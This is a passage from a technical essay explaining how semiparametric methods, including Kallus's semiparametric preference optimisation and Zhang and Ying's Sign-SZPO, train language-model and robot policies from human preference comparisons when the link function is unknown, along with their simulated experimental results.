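Kallus's method aims at the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed divergence budget, so it never has to recover the scale of the reward. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the reference model gives response y to prompt x. If the budget is small enough to constrain the policy, the best policy has the exponential form described earlier,

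π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x),

where τ is the penalty that uses up the budget exactly and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. (This is for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but Kallus covers others too.) Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = τ · h(x,y) + τ · log Z(x), where h(x,y) = log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)).

Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels and the reward gap is τ(h₁ − h₂). If G is the unknown link, the probability that an annotator prefers response 1 is

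G(r₁ − r₂) = G(τ(h₁ − h₂)) = G*(h₁ − h₂),

where G*(v) = G(τv). Stretching an unknown curve by an unknown amount produces another unknown curve, so a researcher who estimates G* doesn't need to know τ.

The result is a single-index model like the commuter's, but the index is h₁ − h₂ instead of x′b. Anyone with access to both models can compute it. In the table above, the best policy for a ratio of 0.61 makes A about twice as likely as B, and B about three times as likely as C. The logarithms of the unrounded factors are 0.68 and 1.12, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.61.

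Direct preference optimisation uses the same index but assumes that G* is logistic. Kallus leaves G* unspecified, and so needs a condition to ensure that two policies are the same if they explain the choices equally well and both use the whole budget. By the additivity argument described earlier, this condition holds when prompts have at least three possible responses and the gaps are varied enough. Kallus also proves that the error in the final policy is at most a fixed multiple of the error in h, ignoring errors in h's scale and in its constant for each prompt.

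The derivation assumes that the developer's family of models contains the best policy. If it doesn't, the choices still follow a single-index model, but no model in the family has the right index. Each training method then produces the model that best fits its own criterion. These models can differ, and the one that fits the preferences best may not earn the highest reward. Kallus's theorems don't cover this case, and a developer has no direct way to check whether a given language model can represent the best policy.

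### Three ways to train without a known link

Kallus adapts three of the econometric estimators described earlier and calls the results semiparametric preference optimisation.

The profiled version follows Cosslett and fits the best non-decreasing link for each candidate policy. The pool adjacent violators algorithm does this quickly. It starts with each choice as its own estimate, then averages neighbouring estimates wherever a higher index has a lower share of wins. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) uses the same algorithm to learn a link for rating players. Kallus proves that the profiled version converges to the best policy but gives no rate. The fitted link is a step function, which makes the objective rough and hard to maximise in small steps.

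The orthogonalised version follows Klein and Spady and estimates the link from comparisons with similar index values. The estimated link isn't constrained to be increasing, so training may end with every reward reversed, but the developer can detect this with a separate set of comparisons and flip the sign. If the policy class is simple enough, the error shrinks at nearly the root-n rate. For more flexible classes, it shrinks like n^(−1/(2+p)), where p measures the flexibility of the class and is below 2.

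The ranking version follows Han and compares pairs with other pairs. Let s be the index of a comparison with the annotator's preferred response placed first, so that s is negative when the policy disagrees with the annotator. Let s′ be the index of a second comparison, defined the same way. Placing the second comparison's preferred response second changes its index to −s′. The first comparison should then rank above the second, which requires s > −s′, or s + s′ > 0. The ranking version counts how often this holds across all pairs of comparisons. It doesn't have to estimate a link, but its guarantee is weaker for flexible policies. In one case that Kallus works out, its error shrinks like n^(−1/12), compared with n^(−1/4) for the orthogonalised version. At these rates, halving the error would take 4,096 times as much data for the ranking version and 16 times as much for the orthogonalised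 version.

A count has no useful gradient, so Kallus trains a version that replaces it with a logistic loss. Direct preference optimisation minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−s)) over comparisons, while this version minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−s − s′)) over pairs of comparisons. The code is almost as simple, but the logistic loss brings back some dependence on the link, and the ranking theorem no longer applies directly. The other two theorems describe the exact maximum of each objective, which gradient training of a neural network may not find.

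After training, the developer still has to scale h so that the policy uses the whole budget. This requires a sample of prompts but no more annotation, and the error it adds shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts. For a language model, Kallus approximates the scaled policy by mixing the trained and reference models' scores for each next token. The approximation is best when the two models stay close.

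### Why a zero median reveals little more than signs

All three versions assume the same link for every comparison. Maximum score allows noise to vary across comparisons, since it assumes only that the noise has a zero median. However, it can recover more than a ranking only when a simple formula, such as a linear index, ties the comparisons together. A neural network can double the reward gap between two responses to one prompt and leave every other gap unchanged. The majority choice in each comparison stays the same, so maximum score could not distinguish the two reward functions even with unlimited data.

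With three responses, the developer would learn only their order. Every row of the budget table fits that order, so the best policy could give B any probability from 18% to 46%. Kallus still considers such training worthwhile, because the policy would improve some reward that ranks each pair of responses the same way as the true reward.

A method that assumes a common link can recover the reward gaps between responses, but it distorts them when annotators' errors are more spread out on some prompts than on others. Suppose there are two prompts, a greeting and a tax question, each with a good response and a bad one. The reward gap is the same for both prompts, and the reference model picks each response half the time. With a budget of 0.2 for the average divergence from the reference model, the best policy gives the good response 81% of the time on both prompts. If annotators' errors are twice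 as spread out on the tax question, a method that assumes a common link will estimate half the gap there. The trained policy will then give the good response 87% of the time for the greeting and 72% for the tax question. Fixing the budget removes an error in the overall scale of the rewards but can't correct a scale that differs between prompts.

### Experiments with a link that isn't logistic

Kallus tested the methods on simulated preferences whose link was the average of two logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other right by s. This is as if each annotator added s to the reward of one of the two responses, chosen at random. The table shows how often annotators prefer the better response.

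| Reward gap | s = 0 (logistic) | s = 0.75 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 63% | 51% |
| 1 | 98% | 87% | 56% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 94% |

At the largest shift, annotators are nearly indifferent between responses until the gap approaches 1.5, then quickly become consistent. This departs severely from the logistic link.

In the first experiment, small neural networks chose among 10 actions after training on 1,000 preference pairs. The true reward came from a randomly chosen network of the same design, so the best policy was in the model class. Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times and compared average rewards at a divergence of 0.2.

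All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As the shift grew, direct preference optimisation got steadily worse. The ranking version held up for small shifts and then declined too, which Kallus attributes to its logistic loss. The profiled version got less reward than the others at first but was almost unaffected by the shift. The orthogonalised version did best at every shift, including zero. Direct preference optimisation had the right link at zero shift, so the orthogonalised version's advantage there must have another source, perhaps the way the networks were trained. Both the profiled and orthogonalised versions started from a short run of direct preference optimisation.

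The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. It wrote two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, another model scored them, and Kallus simulated preferences from the difference in scores, using a gentler version of the same link. As in the first experiment, the methods performed about equally well under the logistic link, and direct preference optimisation did worse relative to the others as the link moved away from logistic. This time the ranking version was the most stable of the three alternatives, and the other two were noisy.

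This experiment is only suggestive. It had four replications and measured rewards on 64 prompts from the set that supplied the training data. Each run took 25 gradient steps with 16 comparisons per step, so those steps used at most 400 of the 5,000 comparisons. Kallus describes both experiments as proofs of concept.

A wrong link can also bias estimates in a much simpler model. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) simulated contests between items with individual merits and recorded features. When the noise was normal, or logistic with a smaller spread than the model assumed, the Bradley–Terry estimate of one item's merit was off by more than 0.16 on average, while a semiparametric estimate was nearly unbiased. The narrower logistic noise differs from the assumed noise only in scale, so this mismatch would not affect a policy trained to a fixed budget. When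 the noise was standard logistic, the Bradley–Terry estimates were usually less biased than the semiparametric ones.

### Learning from the sign of a comparison

Kallus's derivation applies when a policy gives one response and the episode ends. A robot or software agent takes many steps, and chance affects what happens after each one, so the formula for the best policy no longer holds. For such policies, Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, proposed a method that changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction v, runs the old and new policies, and asks several people to compare each pair of runs. The inverse of a known link converts the share who prefer the new run into a reward gap. The policy then moves along v in proportion to the average gap, or the opposite way if the average is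 negative.

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, removed the need for a known link by using only which version most comparisons favour, the current policy or one changed slightly in direction v. The policy moves along v if the majority favours the new version and in the opposite direction otherwise. For a small change, the difference in average reward has the same sign as the slope of the average reward in direction v. When the majority is correct, the policy therefore moves in a direction that increases average reward, though rarely the direction of steepest increase.

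The method assumes that the link is strictly increasing, smooth and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero. It also assumes that average reward varies smoothly with the policy's parameters. The most demanding assumption is that judges compare batches of D runs from each policy and respond to the difference in average reward between the batches.

An example from Zhang and Ying shows why batches are necessary. One policy always earns a reward of 1. Another earns 2 in 25% of runs, 5 in 15% and nothing in the other 60%, for an average of 1.25. If judges always prefer the run with the higher reward, the second policy wins only 40% of single comparisons, so the majority favours the worse policy. If they instead compare batches of four runs by average reward, with ties split evenly, the second policy wins 59% of the time. By averaging, the judges supply the information about gap sizes that single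 comparisons lack. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to average large batches accurately.

Their theorem bounds the slope of the average reward at a policy drawn at random from those visited during training. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

√d · [√(H/T) + 1/(√G′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε],

where d is the number of parameters, H the number of steps in a run, T the number of updates, N the number of comparisons per update and G′(0) the slope of the link at zero. The last term, ε, is the smallest difference in average reward that the judges can reliably detect, and is at most about H/√D. Halving the first term in the brackets takes four times as many updates, and halving the second takes 16 times as many comparisons per update. More updates can't reduce the third term, which depends on the size of the batches. A slope near zero also shows only that small changes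 no longer help, and a much better policy might exist elsewhere. For a model with 600 million parameters, √d is about 24,000, so the bound says little about language models.

In experiments, the method did better than the bound might suggest. Zhang and Ying trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, using one pair of runs per update and 101 simulated judges. The judges' link was either logistic or a straight line that levels off at 0% and 100%. The table gives the average final reward over 50 repetitions. The first three methods assume a logistic link. The evolution strategy keeps whichever policy the judges prefer.

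| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then training | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Zhang and Ying's earlier method | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

With the linear link, the earlier method's reward fell by 22% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by 3% and 2%. Sign-SZPO did slightly worse than the earlier method with the logistic link and better with the linear one.

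The wrong link may not explain the whole difference. The evolution strategy doesn't assume a link, yet its reward fell by 22% on Hopper and rose by a third on HalfCheetah. The linear judges were also less consistent when two runs were close, because their link was less steep at zero. The differences between methods are much larger than the effect of the link on any one of them. On Hopper, the earlier method earned more than twice as much reward as direct preference optimisation under either link.

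The robots' movements were mostly predictable, so the judges could rely on single runs instead of averaging over chance outcomes. In a small grid world with random disturbances, Sign-SZPO again did about as well as the best methods given the right link. Zhang and Ying's earlier method, when given the wrong link, reached a similar final reward but took longer. That test used 1,000 runs and 100 simulated judges between updates, far more feedback than people could easily provide.

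Neither Kallus nor Zhang and Ying tested their methods on human labels. They used simulated judges, which let them change the link while holding the true reward fixed, and measure that reward exactly. With human annotators, the true reward would be unknown. A developer could ask people to compare the outputs of two trained policies, but the win rate would show only which policy's output is preferred more often, and as the batch example shows, that policy can have the lower average reward.
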